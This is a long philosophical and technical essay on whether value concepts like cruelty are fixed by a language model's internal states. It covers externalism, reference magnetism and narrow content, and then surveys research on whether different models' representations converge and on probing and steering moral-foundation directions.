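Some philosophers apply externalism to language models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example adapted from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. She refers to Peano even though she knows nothing else about him, because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can inherit reference in this way, because their training text consists of words with a history of meaningful use.

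If externalists are right, "cruel" in the northern model's output refers to what northerners mean by the word, and "cruel" in the southern model's output refers to what southerners mean by it. The meanings of the models' representations would then not supervene on their latents, because the latents are identical. But the difference in meaning would not affect what the models do. Given the same question about the hen, both would assign the same probabilities to every answer, so they could not both follow local usage. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) identifies the general problem that externalism does not yet explain what kind of internal organisation lets inherited reference guide a model's behaviour.

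Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models inherit meaning at all. They follow Saul Kripke, who held that people who borrow a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has not borrowed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even the implicit intentions this requires. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment.

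That reason is weak, because it applies only to the input. In later layers, the activations for "bat" can vary with context, like those for "bank" in the earlier example. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites strong evidence that models' internal states carry information about both the grammar and the meaning of their inputs. But it points out that models acquire these representations by predicting text, whereas externalist theories often treat action and participation in a society as essential to meaning.

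Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better objection to a related theory. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a body of information in its training data. But millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, the theory implies that a model that gives another Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer. The word "cruel" raises a similar difficulty when a model learns from many societies. There may be no dominant source, or the society that writes the most may determine what the word means in conversations with everyone else.

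### Concepts that change after training

A single society's concept can also change so that it no longer matches the one in its records. Suppose southerners hear about the hens, argue about them for ten years and adopt the northern concept of cruelty. A readout fitted before the debate would then give outdated verdicts, as in the earlier example about theft.

People can reach a new verdict without changing their concept. If southerners discovered that the hens suffer after all, they would call the plucking cruel under their old concept. A model that represented suffering could keep its old readout and would need only the corrected description. But if southerners decide that cruelty no longer requires suffering, the readout has to change. People who change their minds about cruelty may not know whether they have changed their concept or only their beliefs about the facts.

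Developers could retrain the model on newer text, but a society's latest usage is not always an improvement. In another of Sinhababu's examples, someone learns that sexist and racist norms shaped moral judgment for most of history, and then watches politicians win power by promoting them again. If these norms turned out to be the strongest influence on moral concepts across all of time, a causal theory of reference would imply that sexism and racism are right. Sinhababu would accept comparable evidence that water is XYZ, but would not accept this conclusion. A developer who always fitted the readout to current usage would follow a society into moral decline as well as progress.

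If reference depends on influences across all of time, what "right" refers to today depends partly on what people do in the future. No model could contain that information when its training ends, however well it predicted everything written before then.

### Adding society to the base

One reply is to widen the supervenience base, as with the dollar bill, to include the model's training history and the surrounding society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mental contents may supervene on wide physical properties, which include facts about the environment, even if they do not supervene on what is inside the body. With the wider base, North and South no longer match, so they do not refute global supervenience, which compares whole worlds.

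Adding only the training text to the supervenience base would not be enough, because the two societies' texts are identical. The base has to include the people who wrote the text and how they would judge cases they have not yet considered. But then we can remove the model, and which concept they have will still supervene on what remains. The wider claim is true, but the model adds nothing to it. In the same way, whether a bill is a dollar supervenes on who printed it together with the weather that day, even though the weather makes no difference.

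Giving the model information about the society would be more useful. If each model received answers about the hen from local people, northerners and southerners would answer differently, and their answers would produce different activations. The two models would then be in different states, although their weights would still match.

### Would a natural property attract both words?

Another reply denies that the two concepts differ. David Lewis suggested that a word's reference depends both on how people use the word and on how natural the candidate properties are. In this sense, a property is natural if the things that have it really resemble each other. "Has negative charge" is much more natural than "has negative charge or was made on a Tuesday". Philosophers call Lewis's idea reference magnetism, because natural properties attract words whose use only roughly fits them.

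Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson proposed reference magnetism in 2016 as a solution to the Moral Twin Earth problem. If rightness is far more natural than its rivals, the word "right" could refer to it on both planets even though their inhabitants apply the word to different acts. By the same reasoning, "cruel" could refer to a single property in North and South, in which case one of the societies would be wrong about the hen.

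To see how much this would help, suppose the records contain 1,000 verdicts about cruelty and we compare three candidates:

| Candidate for what "cruel" refers to | Recorded verdicts it matches | How natural it is |
|---|---|---|
| Causing needless suffering | 980 | Fairly |
| Abusing an animal or a person | 980 | Fairly |
| A list that copies every record and decides all other cases by coin toss | 1,000 | Not at all |

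Naturalness gives us a good reason to reject the list, even though the list fits the records best. Such a reason is useful because an enormous number of arbitrary readouts will fit any finite set of verdicts. But naturalness does not help us choose between the other two candidates, which are the ones that divide North from South. *Magnetism and Practical Terms* describes a similar limit. If several morally relevant properties are equally natural at the most basic level, some people's moral words may refer to a property other than rightness.

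The reply would be harder to defend if cruelty were shapeless, because only an evaluative property could then be the reference magnet for the word. People who doubt that evaluative properties are natural will not accept that one could play this role. Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, finds the idea of reference magnets interesting but sees little reason to believe its radically externalist versions, in which the world fixes content largely independently of how we think.

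In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) offers a different explanation of why "wrong" seems to keep its reference across communities. He derives it from a theory of how to interpret people, together with assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. On this account, North and South could also share a concept, but showing that they do would require moral assumptions that the models' latents do not supply.

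### Narrow content

A third reply is that externalism applies to only one kind of content. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so exact duplicates must share it. Jerry Fodor described it as a function from contexts to ordinary contents. When people on Earth and Twin Earth think about "water", they share a function c such that:

c(Earth) = H₂O and c(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The northern and southern models likewise share a function that gives one concept of cruelty in North and another in South. This function supervenes on what is inside the models, but it identifies the local concept only after we specify the society. Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block also object that such a function is not really content, because it is neither true nor false until someone supplies a context. Chalmers defends a different kind of narrow content, an aspect of meaning that thinkers can know without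 investigating their surroundings. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have criticised both approaches.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between what a word refers to and its sense, roughly the way the word presents that thing. If meaning is only reference, the representations of a model trained on text lack meaning unless they acquire reference indirectly. But if meaning also includes sense, they may have some meaning. The two identical models could therefore share something like sense.

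Even so, the two models' concept would not match the concepts of both societies. Putnam's twins are alike inside, so they share narrow content. Northerners and southerners, however, would judge the hen differently, so even the narrow content of their concepts probably differs. Crane's objection to Burge leads to the same result. If concepts depend only on dispositions, the two models have the same concept, which must differ from that of at least one society.

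### Having a value concept and being moved by it

Some philosophers think that nobody can fully grasp a value concept without being moved by it. According to expressivists, people who call an act wrong are expressing an attitude against it, not just describing it. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. (They need not be internalists about content.) These views suggest an argument about AI models:

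1. A system has the concept of wrongness only if judging acts to be wrong tends to move it.
2. A system could encode whether every possible act is wrong without having any such tendency.
3. Therefore, a system could encode every application of the concept and still lack it.

Moral Twin Earth gives the first premise some support. We are willing to translate the twins' word as "right" even though they apply it to different acts, partly because they normally do what they call right and give it great weight in their decisions. But it also matters which acts they apply the word to. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an act "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise. We would be inclined to say they were talking about fitness, however strongly the word motivated them.

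Knowing how to apply a concept also doesn't settle whether to act on it. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) considers a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows all the facts about what is right and about what the twins call right, but still has to decide which set of facts to consult when choosing what to do. A model with accurate latents for both northern and southern cruelty would leave the same question open.

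The opposing case begins with the amoralist, someone who knows that stealing is wrong and does not care. Boyd and David Brink, who defends a similar theory, allow that such a person is possible. An amoralist could follow moral arguments, predict whom people will blame and correct others' mistakes about what is wrong. If someone who can do all this lacks the concept of wrongness, it is hard to say what they have failed to understand. A model that recognises a wrong and does it anyway would be in a similar position.

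Others reject the link between motivation and meaning more directly. In *Bad News for Ardent Normative Realists?*, Schroeter and Schroeter argue against the thesis that normative words' roles in guiding and motivating action determine what they refer to. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) go further and suggest that language models grasp morality and other human social constructions "in concept" before developers try to align them with particular values.

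A weaker requirement seems more plausible than the first premise. Perhaps a concept counts as a value concept only if it normally moves the people in a community, though not necessarily all of them. People with severe depression may feel no inclination to do what they know they ought to do, and it would be odd to say they had lost the concept. If models can borrow words from a community, as Lucy borrowed "Peano", a model that is not moved by the concept of wrongness could borrow the word "wrong" from people who are.

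Even the stronger requirement is compatible with V = g(M), because it concerns what it takes to have a concept, not whether a model's state determines the verdicts. Unlike the difference between North and South, the missing motivation could also be a fact about the model itself. Two networks could have identical latents in their middle layers but different weights in their later layers, so that only one refuses to help with acts it represents as wrong. Researchers could find that difference by examining the whole network, but they would still have to decide whether refusing counts as being moved, since a simple filter that blocks certain words also produces refusals.

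## Whether different models realize a concept in the same way

The northern and southern models were identical by construction. Real models differ in size, design, training data and random starting weights, so each might represent cruelty in its own way. Wentworth expects different learners to arrive at roughly the same abstractions, while the passage he cites from Yudkowsky suggests that AI systems think in alien terms. Supervenience could hold for every model in either case. But if each model represents cruelty differently, finding a readout in one would not help us find one in another.

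### Putnam, Fodor and Kim

In 1967, Putnam argued against identifying mental states with brain states, using pain as his example. If pain is a type of brain state, the same physical and chemical state must occur in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and never in a creature without pain. Putnam allowed that parallel evolution might have produced the same state in all these animals, but he thought this a very ambitious assumption. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state, which we identify by its causes and effects.

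In 1974, Fodor extended the argument to other sciences. Economists have a law that bad money drives out good. People have used coins, banknotes, cheques and strings of shells as money, and no useful physical description covers them all. The law can still be true, so the categories of economics don't have to match those of physics.

Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 with the example of jade. If geologists tested a thousand pieces of jade, found that all of them were green, and then discovered that every piece was jadeite, their tests would give them no reason to expect nephrite, the other mineral called jade, to be green. Kim argued that pain would be like jade if its realizations differed as much as Putnam and Fodor supposed. Evidence about human pain would not support conclusions about pain in octopuses, and each kind of nervous system would need its own science of pain.

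Fodor answered that whether a higher-level kind supports laws is an empirical matter, and that psychology seems to have found laws that hold across different mechanisms. He admitted that he could not explain why such different mechanisms produce the same regularities.

Fodor and Kim both have a point about AI models. Suppose every model has its own code for cruelty. A generalisation of Fodor's kind could still hold, for example that models which represent an act as cruel go on to predict anger and blame. Kim's worry applies to generalisations about the code. Even if adding a certain direction makes ten models of one design condemn an act, that may be poor evidence about a model of another design, just as a study of jadeite may be poor evidence about nephrite. Researchers would have to fit a new readout to each model, using new labelled examples.

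### How often does realization really vary?

Later philosophers doubted that multiple realization is as common as Putnam and Fodor assumed. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale pointed out in 1999 that neuroscientists routinely identify the same brain area in different species. They argued that philosophers had described mental states broadly enough for humans and octopuses to share them, but had described brains in so much detail that human and octopus brains counted as different. If we describe mental states and brains at the same level of detail, much of the variation disappears.

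Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that not every physical difference counts as multiple realization. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way, unlike two that use different mechanisms. He and Polger later argued at length that genuine multiple realization is rarer than most philosophers believe.

If we shuffle the order of the activations in a layer and rearrange the weights to match, the layer's list of activations changes but the network computes exactly the same outputs. A sensible comparison between models has to ignore differences like this. It also has to specify a level of detail, because two models could both represent cruel acts as more similar to each other than to kind ones, but differ in which cruel acts they represent as most alike.

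### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and sentences are like shadows of the same events, and a good enough learner might recover the events from either. This convergence would be the AI counterpart of the parallel evolution that Putnam was reluctant to assume.

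Two models may store lists of different lengths, so we can't compare their activations number by number. Instead, we can compare which items each model treats as similar. Mutual nearest neighbours is a measure of this kind. For each item i in a collection of n, we find the k items whose activations are closest to those of i in model A, and call this set N_A(i). We do the same in model B and calculate what share of the neighbours they have in common:

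score = average over all i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the two models share three of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.3. With n items, two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 when n is 1,024.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models, given only pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, given only the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. This is still about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from full agreement is mostly noise or reflects major differences.

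It offers several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions. There is also a mathematical argument about networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. Under idealised conditions, the best such network f satisfies:

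f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

The ratio measures how much more often a occurs near b than in general. If every event produces exactly one image and one sentence, the ratios are the same for images and sentences, so both networks learn the same pattern of similarities.

That condition is doubtful for value concepts. Huh and colleagues discuss a reviewer's example, the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph. Ana's consent is just as hard to photograph. The argument is therefore a weaker reason to expect a vision model and a language model to share a concept of theft than a concept of bicycles. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that some convergence may come from researchers' preference for systems that think like people.

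### Correcting for the size of the network

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even if they have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of activations per item. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of items in one model with those in the other. Even for random numbers, its score is well above zero when there are many activations per item and few items. Another cause is depth, the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each allow 576 comparisons, while two with 80 layers each allow 6,400, so the deeper pair has more chances to get a high score by chance.

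Their remedy, null calibration, estimates what luck alone would produce. They shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, recompute the scores for every pair of layers, and again take the best. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed. If s is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the calibrated score is:

s_cal = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

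Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.27, so the large pair's apparent advantage disappears.

Gröger and colleagues found a similar result when they repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures with captions. Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in the calibrated score with model size. The correlation between shared neighbours and capability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which items are close together, but not in how far apart the items are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation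 Hypothesis.

Even the weaker claim would help transfer some readouts between models. Suppose we judge a new act by the majority verdict on its ten nearest neighbours. If two models share all ten, this readout gives the same answer in both, however different their activations are. The answer could still be wrong in both, because the nearest neighbours may include acts that people judge differently from the new act.

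### Larger samples and finer distinctions

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, but they may not be very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available. They kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbours among up to 15 million captioned pictures.

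| Neighbours compared | Overlap with 1,024 items | Overlap with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The remaining overlap is thousands of times greater than chance but tiny in absolute terms. In the larger collections, a vision model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car. Pairs of models that both process images, or both process text, kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. But the overlap between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so the models seem to share broad categories.

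Koepke and colleagues then tested whether short captions were the cause. They wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs in a thousand categories, and compared how models rank the distances between items. Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Across the whole collection, that agreement reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. But six language models from different families agreed almost perfectly even about distances within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

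Fine distinctions matter especially for values. The two stories about the elder's beard, for example, differ by only a few words, so most models will place them close together. Two models could agree on every broad category and still represent this difference in unrelated ways. The strong agreement between language models is therefore more encouraging than the weak agreement between language and vision, although the captions described photographs, not moral situations.

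### What converges, and where

Several papers from 2026 try to identify what the models share. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that it is the list of attributes each object has. In their model, the activations for an item X are:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every model. M lists how strongly a particular model weights each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A is the model's dictionary, which assigns each attribute a direction. Two models could therefore both encode that an act involves pain and deception but use different directions for these attributes. If few attributes apply to each item and the noise is small, items that share many attributes will be neighbours in every model, even though the distances between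 them differ from model to model.

One test of this used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. These features often matched across vision and language models better than the original activations did. Language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers, also agreed less about rarer words. The error seems to be inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word that is a hundred times rarer would have ten times the error. If this holds for value concepts, models should agree more about "cruel" than about the rarer "magnanimous".

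*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of whether a measure captures local or global structure from the question of whether it captures relations or distances. Earlier comparisons had mixed the two. The paper's global measure of relations uses a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every item. Across the same 204 pairs of models, the share of links that two models had in common rose with capability, much as the share of common neighbours did.

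They then gave each shared link a weight that depends on how closely its length matches in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale:

weight = exp(−|log of the ratio of the two lengths| / t)

A smaller tolerance t makes the comparison stricter. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for t = 1, 0.39 for t = 0.1 and almost zero for t = 0.01. The calibrated scores kept 83 to 86 per cent of their value at t = 1 and less than 6 per cent at t = 0.01. The increase with capability also weakened as the comparison became stricter.

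Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies conflict largely because they test for different kinds of agreement. They found that about 88 per cent of the shared links in the spanning trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little evidence of global agreement.

Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration ruled out global convergence. The threshold for CKA rises with the number of dimensions a layer effectively uses, and calibrating the best match over all layers can erase or reverse a trend. In one family of language models, calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA score from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes, so neither number is strong evidence. But when they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families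 they studied. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The results can also be sensitive to whether extreme activations are clipped. In one model family, larger models had more neighbour overlap with vision models when the researchers first clipped these activations, as Huh and colleagues had done, but less overlap without clipping.

Shi and colleagues also measured how overlap changes as the collection grows from 256 to 16,384 images, with the number of neighbours fixed at ten. The table converts their median rates into the change in overlap each time the collection doubles.

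| Models compared | Change in overlap |
|---|---|
| Unrelated models (chance) | −50% |
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| The same language model trained from two random starting points | −1% |

Part of the collapse that Koepke and colleagues reported therefore comes from testing at a finer scale. The last row suggests that repeating the same training with new random weights preserves even fine similarities. This is encouraging for reusing a readout on a retrained model, but the result comes from only four pairs of small models.

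Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, looked for the layers and dimensions in which models agree. On the Wikipedia pictures, vision models agreed with language models mainly in later layers. Their highest score was 0.143, compared with 0.538 for two vision models. A space of about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models used between 1,536 and 5,120.

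Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models that score higher on tests of reasoning and knowledge do not agree more with vision models. Herbst and colleagues compared 21 language models and found that this depends on the captions. The correlation between agreement with vision models and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46 for Wikipedia's captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a mathematics test. It may therefore reflect knowledge of the visible world more than general capability, which would make it a poor guide to concepts such as promising.

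### How flexible may a translation be?

Even if two models have different codes, we might be able to translate between them. But any two models that merge no inputs trivially share a code if every function counts as a translation. One such function, T, works out which input produced a state of model A and runs model B on it:

T(m) = M_B(M_A⁻¹(m))

This works even for the model with consent hidden in a check digit. The theorem on natural latents guarantees that a function exists, but that function may be just as hard to use.

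Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this problem for translations between a network and an algorithm. To show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable through the map and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it.

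The experiments by Sutter and colleagues went further than their theorem. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The researchers tried to match the models to an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose the name. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched models with random weights almost perfectly, even though those models could not do the task at all. With linear maps, which allow only weighted sums, the match was close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

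The flexible maps themselves had produced much of the match. It broke down when the researchers tested the maps on names that were not in the examples used to fit them. Sutter and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis needs an assumption about how networks encode information, and that we have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

The theorem does not cover translations between two networks, but the same choice arises there.

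| Translation allowed | Differences it ignores |
|---|---|
| Reordering the activations | The arbitrary order of the list |
| Rotation | The choice of axes, but not distances |
| Any invertible linear map | The choice of axes and any stretching of the space |
| Any function | All differences, if neither model merges inputs |

When comparing models' activations, it is reasonable for many purposes to allow linear maps but nothing more flexible. If a network's last step is a weighted sum, multiplying its activations h by an invertible matrix V and its final weights W by V⁻¹ leaves the outputs unchanged, because (WV⁻¹)(Vh) = Wh. The distances between items may change, however. Shi and colleagues found this kind of variation in simple linear networks trained without any preference between the equivalent solutions. None of 48 pairs of networks had closely matching distances or neighbours, even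 with very large samples. Adding a penalty on large weights made the pairs match reliably. A difference in realization can therefore be an accident of training that developers can remove.

A linear map also carries simple readouts from one model to another. Suppose the activations of A are approximately a linear function of those of B, so that h_A ≈ T h_B, and that w · h_A is a good readout for cruelty in A. Then:

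w · h_A ≈ w · (T h_B) = (Tᵀw) · h_B

The list Tᵀw, where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns exchanged, is a readout for B, and we can find it without new labels for cruelty. Huh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers used a linear layer to join parts of two networks, and the combined network still worked well. In one case, a single linear map let a language model describe images from a vision model's activations. Matches found with linear maps are stronger evidence of a shared code than matches that only a more flexible map can find.

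Even a good linear match between two models doesn't show what the matching states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough without an account of what determines its content. A direction that two models share might track violence instead of cruelty, just as a probe in a single model might.

### From captions to cruelty

These comparisons between models use photographs, videos, captions, object categories and common words, and none tests value concepts. The closest evidence comes from comparing models with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, including one on moral judgment. In that study, researchers trained language models further on moral reasoning or on brain recordings, and neither kind of training consistently improved the match between the models and people's brain activity. This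 is weak evidence against the idea that models and brains represent morality in the same way, because the extra training may have been ineffective.

Language models represent concepts much more like each other than like vision models. This suggests that a readout for cruelty is more likely to transfer between two language models than between a language model and a vision model, and most likely to transfer between two training runs of the same design. But similar representations of bicycles and dogs give us little reason to expect similar representations of unusual cases of cruelty, since those cases are rare in text and often depend on facts that no picture shows.

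A fairly simple, direct test would be to fit a linear map between two language models using text unrelated to morality, then use it to transfer a cruelty readout from one to the other. Researchers could test the transferred readout on pairs of stories that differ in a single morally important detail, such as whether the man meant to shave the elder or to shame him. They should also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, to check that the map alone does not produce the result. If the readout transferred only to models from the same family, Kim's comparison with jade would be apt. If it transferred across families with different designs and training data, one readout could work for many models, at least for the kinds of cases tested.

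## Whether evaluative distinctions are found inside language models

A readout for cruelty can transfer from one model to another only if the first model's activations contain a signal it can detect. Most researchers who have looked for moral distinctions in activations take their labels from Moral Foundations Theory. This psychological theory holds that moral judgment draws on distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. A rival theory reduces them all to perceived harm.

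### Directions for five moral concerns

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of the same models further trained to follow instructions.

The team started from short vignettes that psychologists had written, such as one about a girl who laughs when another pupil forgets her lines in a play. They used a language model to expand the set to about 200 vignettes for each concern, and added about 200 that break a social convention without raising a moral issue. At each layer, the direction for care is the difference between two averages, scaled to length one:

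v ∝ (average h for care vignettes) − (average h for convention vignettes)

They then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern and that had not been used to build the directions. In all seven base models and for all five concerns, posts about the concern lay further along its direction, on average, than non-moral posts did. Training on ordinary text prediction is therefore enough to produce some sensitivity to each concern.

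The separation was modest, however. Even at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart, the median base model's direction for authority ranked a random post about authority above a random non-moral post only 61 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for loyalty was 56 per cent, and chance would give 50 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the directions as "highly separable". A probe fitted to Reddit posts might do better, since the directions came from single tidy sentences.

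Further training changed the separation differently across models. At the base model's best layer, the gap between posts about care and non-moral posts grew by 0.35 standard deviations in the 8-billion-weight Llama model. In the smallest Qwen model, the gap shrank for all five concerns. Further training had a larger effect on the Llama model's consistency across layers. Non-moral posts scored higher than moral ones along the model's directions at 33 per cent of layers before the training and at 4 per cent afterwards.

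### Sparse features and steering

Yu and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into simpler features. For each concern and layer, they took the ten features closest to the moral direction, had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that activated them, and asked people who knew the theory to check the descriptions. Some features under care responded to graphic accounts of suffering, and others to collective tragedies such as school shootings. Other features matched their concern much less closely. One under authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one under fairness to the strength of medical evidence. Yu and colleagues could not confidently assign any features to loyalty.

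To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the team added αv to the activations at one layer, varying α from −20 to 20 per cent of their usual size, while the model answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose almost linearly with α.

The table shows the change in score at the strongest setting for two model families, calculated from the paper's overall slopes. The questionnaire uses a five-point scale.

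| Model | Change in the base model | Change after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.08 points | 0.28 points |
| Mistral, 7 billion weights | 0.03 points | 0.52 points |

These effects are small, but steering did little harm to general knowledge, with test scores falling by at most 2.25 percentage points. Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the steepest reliable slope for each concern, so steering at a typical layer would have a smaller effect. In four of the models, they also steered with the ten sparse features combined, which had a larger effect than the original direction in 17 of 20 comparisons.

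They then pushed the models from authority towards care and gave them a different questionnaire about personal values. The answers moved in the direction psychologists would predict in 64 of 84 cases, but the models' descriptions of their own politics moved as predicted in only 4 of 14. The directions therefore influence what models say about values in general. Questionnaires like these don't test whether the directions also influence verdicts on particular acts.

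### Six probes and what they share

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, examined three base models from one developer, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each of six moral concerns, including liberty, the study used 40 moral sentences, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. A linear probe fitted to 32 of the pairs for each concern distinguished moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly in the other eight.

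The study mainly compares the probes' directions with each other. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the six moral directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. For six non-moral concepts, such as tense, grammaticality and sentiment, the average was 0.013 with probes built in the same way. The moral directions are therefore distinct but have something in common.

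The moral concepts may have emotion in common rather than morality, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that the study did not include the control that would settle this, a set of emotional but non-moral concepts. Sentiment was only one of the six non-moral concepts, so the comparison could not reveal a component that emotional concepts share.

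The directions also depend heavily on the examples. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in the 7-billion-weight model from 30 of the psychologists' original vignettes. For each concern, the new direction and the earlier one had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, directions for different concerns had an average cosine of about 0.4 when they came from the same set of sentences. A care direction was therefore closer to a loyalty direction from the same sentences than to a care direction from other sentences. Five vignettes per concern is very few, so noise probably explains part of this gap. Even so, the gap is a reason not to assume that a model has a single care direction.

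The study also included 300 short dilemmas, each setting two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. Probes for the 15 pairs of concerns distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences with an average accuracy of 94.2 per cent, but they did not have to decide what the nurse should have done. Each probe was tested on only about four examples, and the accuracy figure uses the best of 16 layers.

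About 12 per cent of a typical dilemma direction lay in the plane formed by the directions for its two concerns, compared with 4 per cent for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that much of the rest represents the conflict itself. Some of it may reflect the difference between a story and a plain statement.

### Do models group moral concerns as people do?

Neither study found that the concerns fall into the two groups Moral Foundations Theory predicts. In the theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities.

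Reblitz-Richardson's test could not have confirmed the predicted grouping at the usual threshold of 0.05. Six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a p-value of 0.10. In the smallest model, the p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. This is weak evidence against the grouping.

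The larger study provides stronger evidence. Yu and colleagues found that fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14 models. Loyalty and authority were close together in every model, and sanctity was separate from the others in 12. Their claim that models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment" goes well beyond these results.

The two studies seem to disagree about sanctity, which Reblitz-Richardson's clustering method grouped with care at 10 of 16 layers. But at the three layers for which the paper gives every cosine, care and sanctity are less similar than the average pair. The method may have grouped them because both are far from the rest. If so, the studies roughly agree that fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together, with care and sanctity farther away.

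A mismatch with the theory is weak evidence about whether models have the distinctions that human values depend on. Yu and colleagues cite research by Mohammad Atari and others that found the relations between the concerns varied considerably across societies, so there may be no single human pattern to match. Supervenience also doesn't require the concerns to be arranged in any particular way.

### Moral content and moral verdicts

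Telling moral text from neutral text is much easier than telling right from wrong. A probe that separates moral sentences from remarks about the weather might give "A man kicked a dog" and "A man stopped a boy from kicking a dog" the same score, because both concern care.

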